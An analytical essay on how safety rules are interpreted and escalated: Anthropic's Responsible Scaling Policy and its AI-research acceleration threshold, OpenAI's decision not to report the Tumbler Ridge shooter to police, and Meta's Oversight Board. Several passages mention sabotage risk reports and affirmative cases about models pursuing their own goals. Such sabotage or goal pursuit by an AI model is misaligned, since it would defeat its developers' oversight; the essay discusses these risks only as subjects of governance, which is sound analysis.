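| The same, if the case depends heavily on the dangers of other companies' models | Internal experts | The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust | Nobody |
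| Who reviews a Risk Report from outside | Anthropic | The Trust, by approving the choice | The board, consulted |
| Whether to hold an additional outside review | The Trust | The Trust, whose request Anthropic must carry out | Nobody |
| Amendments to the policy | The chief executive and the officer | The board | The Trust, consulted |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, whereas Anthropic's officer decides jointly with the chief executive. The Risk Report goes to both of them for "final review and approval". This suggests that either could block it, but version 3.4 has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

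The board and the Trust usually learn of a decision after the other two have made it. They gain a veto when Anthropic relies on what it calls marginal risk, the argument that a dangerous model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. Requiring more approval makes sense here because a company in a race will find that argument attractive. However, the veto applies only if the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, and the officer interprets phrases like that. The officer's reading can therefore determine whether the officer's own decision needs higher approval.

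Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) required the company only to consult the Trust when choosing outside reviewers. Since version 3.2, published in April, the Trust has had the power to approve the choice and to request a review itself, and it receives regular briefings. It still has only a right to be consulted on amendments.

Rulings on unclear clauses have the least procedure of all. Staff have no duty to refer a doubtful clause to the officer, and the officer has no deadline for answering. The policy doesn't say what applies in the meantime or require the ruling to be written down. Anthropic must publish and log every change to the policy's text, but a ruling that leaves the text alone can go unrecorded. An appeal would also be awkward. The board approves amendments, but the chief executive and the officer propose them, so on a literal reading a board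 that disagreed with the officer's interpretation would have to wait for the officer to propose the correction. Directors have other ways to put pressure on an executive, but the policy doesn't provide one for this purpose.

### Reporting a breach and asking about one

Anthropic has a separate written procedure for staff who think it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, analysed the text Anthropic published in December 2025. The procedure covered only suspected breaches of that policy and left other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not made public. It was specifically for employees and board members, though research partners and organisations that evaluate models seemed able to use it too. People using the procedure could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, and their reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

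Anthropic circulated a revised text internally in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. According to Anthropic, the new text adds reporting channels, conforms to version 3.0 of the policy, and gives employees a way to make informal inquiries about potential violations.

Under versions 3.0 and 3.4, an employee who makes a formal report can choose who receives it, and the options must include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic must then investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and document its findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones, and is told promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic may also tell the public about such a breach, but does not have to. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member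 of the board.

That last rule matters because the officer both interprets the policy and receives complaints that someone has broken it. Suppose the officer rules that an overnight scan counts as "monitoring", as in the earlier example of the Friday release, and an engineer thinks the ruling is plainly wrong. The engineer can report the release as a breach, but the officer has already decided that it isn't one. The report has to go to a director only if it concerns the officer's conduct, and an honest misreading may not count as misconduct. The engineer would do better to report to the other executive, who can look at the matter afresh, though version 3.4 does not give that executive the power to overrule the officer.

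The path for informal inquiries now lets an employee who is unsure whether a colleague has broken a rule ask before accusing anyone. This is an improvement, and few published frameworks have anything like it. But Anthropic described the path as one for questions about "potential RSP violations", so it is meant for employees who suspect a violation. An engineer who needs to know which safeguard to build by Friday would instead have to ask the officer, under the officer's general duty to interpret the policy. Anthropic also did not say, when it announced the path, how quickly an answer must come or whether the employee may rely on it.

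### Two ambiguities admitted in October 2024

Anthropic published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 15 October 2024, together with a review of its first year under version 1.0. The company had found four instances in which it did not fully meet the letter of the policy, and two of them involved unclear wording.

The first concerned timing. The policy required new evaluations every three months, and Anthropic had finished the latest round three days late. It blamed an ambiguous definition of the interval. At least one outside reader had already asked whether the three-month limit applied during a model's training or only afterwards. In version 2.0, Anthropic clarified the definition and also doubled the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had forced teams to rush. That may have been true, but a three-day overrun did not justify adding three months. Anthropic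 presented the clarification and the longer interval as a single repair, although they were separate decisions.

The other ambiguity was about "placeholder tasks", which version 1.0 had specified for testing how well a model could act on its own. Anthropic replaced them with tasks it considered a better test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It did so without amending the policy, but later acknowledged that one could read the old text as requiring an amendment. Version 2.0 removed the problem by no longer fixing the tests in advance. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

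In the remaining two shortfalls, Anthropic failed to follow fairly clear rules. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it make several attempts or reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. It started tracking the first problem systematically. It changed the policy in response to the second, because it could not yet measure such a margin with confidence.

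Anthropic judged that all four instances had posed minimal risk, and it promised to "proactively clarify policy ambiguities". Few companies voluntarily disclose a three-day delay, and the admission made the ambiguities public without an accusation from outside. But in both cases the correction came after staff had acted on one reading, and an escalation route is meant to provide it before they act.

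### Claude Opus 4.6 and a threshold that was hard to rule out

By February 2026, the difficulty lay more in the evidence than in the wording. Version 2.2 of the policy was then in force, and its AI R&D-4 capability threshold covered models able to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

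On 10 February, Anthropic announced it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The doubt was probably about both the test results and how much of a junior researcher's job a model must do to count as automating it.

When Anthropic launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that one. It published the external version of the report for Opus 4.6 together with the determination. Such a report covers much the same danger as the affirmative case, so although Anthropic's answer was "no", it did a large part of what a "yes" would have required.

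OpenAI had faced a similar doubt five days earlier with GPT-5.3-Codex, but did not write the safeguards report that its critics thought was due. Anthropic's approach protected better against the company being wrong, because a mistaken "no" would leave a smaller gap in the precautions. It also made the determination less important, which reduced the temptation to slant the answer.

There is still reason to question the determination. Since version 2.0, Anthropic had required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. That requirement is hard to reconcile with an admission that the threshold was difficult to rule out confidently, and a strict reader could have concluded that Opus 4.6 had to be treated as past it. The question lost its practical importance two weeks later, when Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped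 the entry-level threshold. Regular Risk Reports replaced the sabotage report.

### Three wordings of one threshold

Version 3.0 kept a higher threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. On 2 April, five weeks after publication, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress.

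An example from the policy shows how much the choice between the two readings matters. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient. This is a ninefold "effective scaleup" ($3 \times 3 = 9$). Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives $9^2 = 81$. Now suppose instead that AI tools double researchers' productivity and, generously, that algorithms then improve twice as fast, by a factor of $3^2 = 9$ a year. The supply of computing power still only triples, so the total is $3 \times 9 = 27$, which on a logarithmic scale is one and a half times the normal rate. The company would then have crossed its threshold on the productivity reading, but would still be well short of it on the reading that Anthropic adopted.

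Anthropic said on its website that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. It was a little franker in the policy's changelog, which lists "some substantive changes" to the threshold, made to better reflect the underlying intent. Both descriptions are defensible if Anthropic had always intended to measure overall progress. Outsiders can't check whether it had, because they have no record of its intention from before the question arose.

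Version 3.4 introduced a third wording to address a further problem. AI tools might make up for a slowdown elsewhere, leaving progress steady or even slowing but still much faster than it would have been without them. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of a runaway process in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and steady progress gives no strong reason to expect one. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

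The third wording gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, measured against both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

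### The threshold in November 2026

A real case soon depended on this wording. METR examined Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

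METR's wider investigation, published the same day, covered more recent models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared these findings with the policy and thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

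A measurement like this cannot settle by itself whether progress has doubled. The best estimate is just below two and the range includes two, but the policy does not specify how sure Anthropic must be. The required level of certainty is a matter of interpretation, so the officer decides it.

Anthropic answered on 10 November in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing. Eight days earlier, it had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had now determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible only because the policy counts a doubling that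 Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

The determination is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic kept rewording the threshold to avoid meeting it, but it is poorly documented. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and the prospectus did not specify which future models were meant, how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them or when. Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from passing on some of the forecasts. Later readers who want to know how close to a doubling is close enough will find one decided case but not the reasoning behind it. Shortly before trading began on 19 November, the news reached a wider audience when the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

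Meeting the threshold called for a set of company plans, including ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of important AI development work, and systematic tests of the models' behaviour, but it did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. An outside review also becomes compulsory if a Risk Report covers a model over the threshold and the public version omits important information. A neighbouring column lists much stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

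### The power to rewrite the policy

Earlier versions of the policy had promised more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version set out ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Anthropic was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

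Over several amendments, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, so that tests for ASL-4 would be ready by the time it had an ASL-3 model. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, recorded that it would not maintain this commitment. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and that it would be more sensible to review the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. Hart described a similar difficulty in writing rules for cases nobody has seen. But when a company defines tests early, the people who set them do not yet know which product the tests will hold back, and the new arrangement gives up that advantage.

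Six weeks later, in version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by amending a footnote. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from users defeating a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is reasonable, but the amendment went well beyond clarifying a phrase, because it changed what the company had to protect against.

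Version 3.0 then removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It also cited unclear thresholds as a reason for dropping the duties attached to them. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), Anthropic explained that in biology, for instance, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. Anthropic could instead have taken precautions while the answer was in doubt, as it had for Opus 4.6.

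Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has developed, or will "imminently" develop, a model over the AI research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The November determination may have met the first condition. The second is very hard to meet in a close race, and Anthropic decides whether it has been met.

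Critics objected that Anthropic had broken a promise and that it could do so easily. In the first of two posts on version 3.0, thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but argued that people had relied on the old commitments in making important decisions. In the second, thezvi concluded that because Anthropic can change the contents at any time, "the central principle is trust". In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had rejected OpenAI's reading of its own clause in February, included version 3.0 in a list of complaints about Anthropic. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin also criticised a second, weaker framework, which Anthropic uses for legal compliance and which has no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Version 3.4 confirms that the company deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so a regulator who enforces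 only those documents could not hold Anthropic to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made the original commitments, advocated the rewrite and considers the strategy of making specific commitments a mistake. Chief executive Dario Amodei answered Calvin with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including its support for SB 53 and its delay of the Mythos model. Defenders also rightly distinguish between amending a policy and violating it. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences, so outsiders can see what has changed. They could not do so when OpenAI settled the meaning of its clause in a note to a system card.

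Publishing changes to the policy lets readers see when a rule has been loosened, but it does not prevent the loosening, and the changelog does not always make it easy to notice. In version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" had to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report. Version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic seek comprehensive internal feedback. The changelog mentions this only briefly, under version 3.1, as a change in how the company uses such feedback, and describes that version's changes as mostly clarifications. An outside firm is to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but it will not judge whether the decisions were right or whether an amendment weakened the rules.

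Anthropic has since chosen to slow down, though no rule required it to, and Amodei announced the measures on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It will wait longer if the improvements are not sufficient by then. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make the next one more capable, though safety and security work may continue.

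*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the improvements are good enough. It also points out that the 14-day rule depends on a line between capability research and safety research that Anthropic draws for itself. Plenty of work, such as a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, falls on both sides of that line, so questions about what the rule covers will almost certainly arise.

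UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering another revision of the policy to preserve human control over the development of its frontier models. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose the new wording, and the board could approve it over the Trust's objection.

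## When to call the police: OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

AI companies also have safety rules about their users, and one of the hardest to apply is when to report a user to the police. In June 2025 some OpenAI employees wanted to report a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence, but company leaders decided against it. On 10 February 2026, according to police, the same user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims were the shooter's mother and 11-year-old half-brother, at home, and five pupils and an education assistant, at the local secondary school. The shooter injured about 25 others and died by suicide at the school.

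### The decision of June 2025

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) first made public OpenAI's decision about whether to call the police. Over several days, the suspect had described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged the messages. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that human reviewers then had to determine whether the account had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether it warranted a referral to the police.

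OpenAI had clear grounds to ban the account and did so. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the Canadian police, and that some urged leaders to do so because they saw the messages as a sign of possible real violence. The leaders declined. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not cover this decision, since it deals with the release of models and with harm on a far larger scale.

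OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting. Once the shooter's name was public, the company also discovered a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users who come back had missed.

### What "credible" and "imminent" left open

According to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI's test for referring a case to the police was whether it involved an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI worded this slightly differently in *Helping people when they need it most*, published in the summer of 2025, about two months after the decision. There it wrote that if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", it "may refer" the case to the police. Under that wording, OpenAI did not have to refer a case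 even if it met the test.

The two adjectives raise different kinds of doubt. Whether a threat is credible depends mostly on facts about the user. The same description of a shooting could come from a novelist, an angry teenager or someone with a rifle and a plan, and a reviewer who has only the conversation may be unable to tell them apart. The police in British Columbia had more information, because they had visited the shooter's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it.

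Somebody at OpenAI had to decide whether "imminent" meant within the next few hours, within the next month, or at any time if the user seemed serious enough, and no police file could have settled that. OpenAI has not published anything about the case that explains how its leaders understood the word.

Read strictly, the word "imminent" supports OpenAI's decision not to call the police, because the attack came eight months later. The delay doesn't prove that the risk in June was low, since a person can be close to violence and draw back. But a reviewer who saw no date for an attack and no sign of hurry could have concluded in good faith that the threat was not imminent.

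The strict reading works badly in combination with a ban, though. Waiting for a threat to become imminent makes sense if you can keep watching the person, but OpenAI gave up its only means of watching this user when it closed the account. If the plans became more definite in the autumn, its reviewers could have learned of it only by finding the second account. The decision that the threat was not yet imminent was therefore final in practice.

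OpenAI's stated threshold refers to a *risk* of harm, but O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI's later changes to its criteria suggest that the leaders may have looked for planning. That would be a narrower test than the stated one, because a user may be dangerous without having typed out a plan.

### Who made the decision

The first reports attributed the decision only to OpenAI's "leaders". *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes how OpenAI and the plaintiffs now disagree about who those leaders were. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found that the messages "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. They allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled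 the recommendation, and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified that decision.

One complaint makes this allegation "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes it but cannot yet prove it from first-hand knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that they define the standards for referrals and apply them. He also denied that political or public-relations factors played any role. In the statement that Bond quotes, however, Kwon did not say who made the decision.

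On either account, the investigators' view was only a recommendation. That is not wrong in itself, because sending police to someone's home has legal consequences that an investigator may not be trained to judge. But it matters who can overrule the investigators and on what grounds. A lawyer who thinks the evidence falls short of the threshold is still applying the rule, while an executive who worries about headlines is replacing it with a different one. The plaintiffs allege the latter, OpenAI denies it, and outsiders cannot check without a published record of the reasons.

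Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argued in a *New York Times* interview that the company has a motive to be reluctant about police referrals, because they force it to reveal how its product may be adding to the danger (relayed in SFist's *ChatGPT Has Now Been Used In Two High-Profile, Violent Attacks*, 2026). Marple knows how the team operated, but he worked there the year before the June 2025 decision, so his remark is better evidence about the company's incentives than about what happened in this case.

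### Privacy and warning

OpenAI's stated reasons were more respectable. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement may cause individuals and families. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and many of those who write about violence are frightened, ill or making up a story. A police visit can do them real harm. Other users who hear of it may stop confiding in the chatbot, including some it would have directed to help.

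How much weight this deserves depends on how many false alarms there would be. OpenAI's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, but doesn't say how many accounts its systems flag for violence. As an invented example, suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, of which 10 belong to people who will go on to attack someone. Suppose the reviewers are very good, and refer 9 of those 10 to the police but only 5 per cent of the rest. They would then refer 9 future attackers and about 500 other people ($0.05 \times 9{,}990 \approx 500$), so fewer than 2 in every 100 referrals would concern a future attacker.

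Despite that result, the 509 referrals might still be justified, depending largely on what the police do with them. Sending armed officers to a house each time would mean 500 needless visits, which would be a serious harm. If an officer first checks the name against existing records, most cases may end there with little harm to anybody. In this case, such a check could have found the earlier visits and the removal of the guns.

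Similarly, Marple argued that the police, not OpenAI's staff, should judge whether a threat is credible. He suggested that AI companies submit reports to federal investigators, as banks do when they notice suspicious transactions. A bank can file such a report without establishing that the customer has committed a crime. The scheme would leave the factual question to people who have more of the facts, but it would produce too many reports, because a company that loses nothing by reporting will tend to report whatever might later embarrass it.

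Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, answered the privacy argument with a comparison to therapy. He told the *New York Times* that a therapist who knows that someone will get hurt has an obligation to warn them. The comparison is partly fair, but OpenAI's reviewers had less basis for knowing this, because they had only a few days of text, whereas a therapist has met the patient, perhaps many times, and can ask more questions.

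Privacy did not prevent OpenAI from making a referral. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the company's privacy policy for users outside the European Union and the United States, including the version in force in June 2025, let it share personal data with authorities to protect the public. The policy left that choice to OpenAI. Staff had also read the messages before they debated a referral, so part of the intrusion into the user's privacy had already happened.

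The privacy argument is stronger against a law that would make such reports compulsory. Geist (2026) made this argument in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, when Canadian politicians were considering reviving an earlier bill, C-63. That bill exempted private messages and, apart from a narrow exception for child sexual abuse material, did not require companies to search for harmful content. A duty to find dangerous chatbot users would almost inevitably make companies analyse private conversations. OpenAI already does this, but other companies might start, and all of them would have a legal reason to examine conversations more closely. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), Geist preferred making the companies' practices more open.

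### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, met its representatives on 24 February 2026 and came away disappointed. In O'Leary's letter two days later, OpenAI said it had made its referral criteria "more flexible", to allow for users who do not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack but may still be about to commit one. It said mental-health and behavioural experts now helped assess difficult cases. The company promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who open new accounts, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

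O'Leary wrote in the letter that, under the new protocol, OpenAI would report the same account to the police if the company discovered it now.

Yet the wording of the test had hardly changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, still makes a referral depend on "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The evidence that failed the test in June 2025 would now pass because OpenAI had changed its guidance on how to apply those words. An outsider who compared only the old and new wording of the test would have missed the most important change.

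The April text is firmer in one respect, as OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it "may refer" such cases and now writes "we notify law enforcement". The text also describes the stages of review. Trained staff examine each flagged account in context and can dismiss the matter, act on it or pass it on for closer review. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which uses "structured criteria" to assess the risk.

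The policy does not specify who makes the final decision on a referral and how quickly, or what happens when the investigators and their superiors disagree. Users can appeal a ban they think is wrong, but the policy offers no comparable route to an employee who thinks the company is wrong not to call the police, which was the disagreement in June 2025.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago" and had changed its protocol over the same period, so at least part of the work came before the shooting. She did not say in the letter that the company then reviewed the cases it had decided under the old criteria. If the new criteria were already in use by early February, a second look at the accounts that had divided the staff could have led OpenAI to report this one to the police before the attack. A company that relaxes a threshold because it was too strict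 has good reason to re-examine the cases that only just failed it, and a written record of close decisions makes those cases easy to find.

### The rule, the route and the judgement

Marc Miller, a Canadian minister who met OpenAI's representatives in February, said that the company had "made an egregious human error", according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. He thus blames the judgement of the people who made the decision. OpenAI blames the criteria for calling the police, saying that better ones would have led to a different decision. The plaintiffs blame the escalation route, which they say let people without training in threats overrule those who had it.

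The evidence is strongest against the rule. It required an imminent threat, which was a poor fit for a company that bans the user and so cannot wait to see what the user does next. OpenAI conceded in its revision that the criteria were too rigid. Blaming the rule is also the most comfortable explanation for OpenAI, because nobody in particular has to answer for it. But the explanation is incomplete, because some employees who worked under the same rule wanted to make the referral, so the rule did not force the leaders to decide against it.

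It is harder to say whether the leaders judged badly, because the conversations that have since become public are not a fair guide to what they saw. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) describes a *Mother Jones* investigation which found that the shooter had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months, but the messages that alarmed the staff in June 2025 covered several days. Readers who now see the worst of the conversations and know about the shooting will find the danger more obvious than a reviewer could have at the time. Still, the employees who urged a referral saw the danger without that hindsight.

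A single case can't show whether OpenAI applied its threshold consistently. Wells reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement* that staff had objected to the company's silence when users described plans for real-world violence. The plural "failures" in the headline suggests that the June 2025 disagreement was not isolated. To establish inconsistency, one would have to compare the cases OpenAI failed to report with those it did report and look for differences that the threshold could explain. In February the company promised to work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". Figures on referrals, with anonymised examples of reported and unreported cases, would allow such a comparison.

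A referral might not have saved anyone. The police already knew the shooter and had once taken guns from the home, and they might have done nothing more with a report about a chatbot. But they might also have connected the report with what they knew. OpenAI gave up that chance when it decided in June not to refer the case, and it made that decision without the police records that would have helped most.

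Regardless of who was right, the route was plainly defective because reviewers referred hard questions to the leaders, and if the leaders said no, the matter ended there. The experts OpenAI has since brought in may improve the advice that reaches the person deciding, but the company still writes the threshold and has the last word on whether a case meets it.

### The lawsuits and Bill C-34

Altman apologised in an open letter dated 23 April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) noted that the letter did not mention the employees who had recommended a report. It also noted that OpenAI could reverse its new policies at any time, since no Canadian law required them.

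By then the family of a 12-year-old girl whom the shooter had gravely wounded had sued in British Columbia. Seven families sued in San Francisco on 29 April, and thirty people who had been at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, followed on 2 September. Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI's walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

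The province and the local school district brought their own case in California on 21 September. They are seeking damages, including the cost of a new school, as well as changes to ChatGPT and the release of the shooter's conversations. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that OpenAI had given the conversations to the RCMP but refused to share them with the provincial government. When parts of them appeared in the press a few days later, the federal government said they raised "serious questions", according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*.

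As of late September, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI was responsible. If the cases go ahead, they may force the company to disclose who made the decision and why. Two other inquiries could help reveal this. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375* lists reports that British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest, and that Canada's AI safety institute has gained access to OpenAI's protocols and is preparing a report.

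In June, the federal government introduced *Bill C-34*, whose two main parts are a Digital Safety Act and an act to create a Digital Safety Commission (Department of Justice Canada, 2026). Chatbot companies would have a duty to act "responsibly" and would need crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, adds that they would have to publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work, interrupt certain crisis conversations and direct the user to human help.

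Neither description of the bill mentions a duty to warn the police about a user, which is different from directing the user to help. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported that Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted. Bruno, a cybersecurity expert, opposes a blanket duty to report every disturbing conversation because it would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He objects equally to "a private threshold that nobody can examine". A regulator that inspected the threshold and a sample of decisions, without receiving every conversation, would partly meet both concerns.

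The bill was still before Parliament on 24 September. Officials had estimated in June that it could take a year to pass and that setting up the regulator would take another 18 months, so the commission is unlikely to start work before the end of 2028.

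## Meta's Oversight Board: an outside body whose rulings bind the company

OpenAI made the final decision on whether to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and its employees had no outside body they could take the question to. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has given up the final decision on some questions about what people may post. The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, can order Meta to remove or restore a post, and Meta has to obey. The board took its first cases in October 2020 and had 21 members at the end of 2025. No other social media company had followed Meta's example by then, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's report on its first five years.

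### How a case reaches the board

The board works under two main documents, its charter (Oversight Board, 2023) and its more detailed bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025). Under these, someone who posted content or reported someone else's can appeal to the board after exhausting Meta's own appeals. Meta can also refer a case that is "significant and difficult", meaning the content has serious or large-scale effects and there are strong arguments both for removing it and for leaving it up.

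The board may decline any case, and a committee of its members selects which ones to hear. Facebook (2021), as Meta was then called, reported that it had referred 26 decisions to the board by the end of March 2021 and that the board had accepted three. A panel of five members, including at least one from the region most affected, deliberates on each selected case in private, and no panel member may abstain. The full board sees the draft decision and can send the case to a new panel by majority vote. The published decision includes the reasons and any dissent, and later panels must treat it as "highly persuasive" when the facts are similar.

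| Step | Time limit in the bylaws |
|---|---|
| A user appeals to the board after Meta's final decision | 15 days |
| The board selects the case | 90 days, or longer in exceptional circumstances |
| The board decides a standard case | About 90 days after it announces the selection |
| The board decides an urgent case | 30 days |
| Meta carries out the ruling | 7 days |
| Meta replies publicly to a recommendation or advisory opinion | 60 days |

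A standard case can therefore take six months. Until the board rules, Meta decides what happens to the post. This arrangement is tolerable in a dispute about nudity in a painting but works badly for a threat or a faked video, which may do most of its harm in the first few days. The 30-day procedure is meant for such cases, but the board's co-chairs can use it only if Meta has asked for it or consents.

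### What binds Meta and what does not

The Board's ruling on a particular post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it finds this technically and operationally feasible.

The board also gives two kinds of advice that do not bind Meta. It can attach recommendations to a ruling, such as defining a term or changing a penalty. It can also write a policy advisory opinion on a general question, but outside a case it can do this only at Meta's request. Meta has to consider both kinds of advice and respond publicly, but it may refuse to follow them.

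The charter does not explain why it draws the line there, but the division resembles that between a court and a legislature. Meta writes the rules, and the board interprets them in light of the company's stated values and human rights norms. A policy change may require new software and more staff, and it affects billions of posts. If the board could order such changes, it would be running part of the company without having to fund it.

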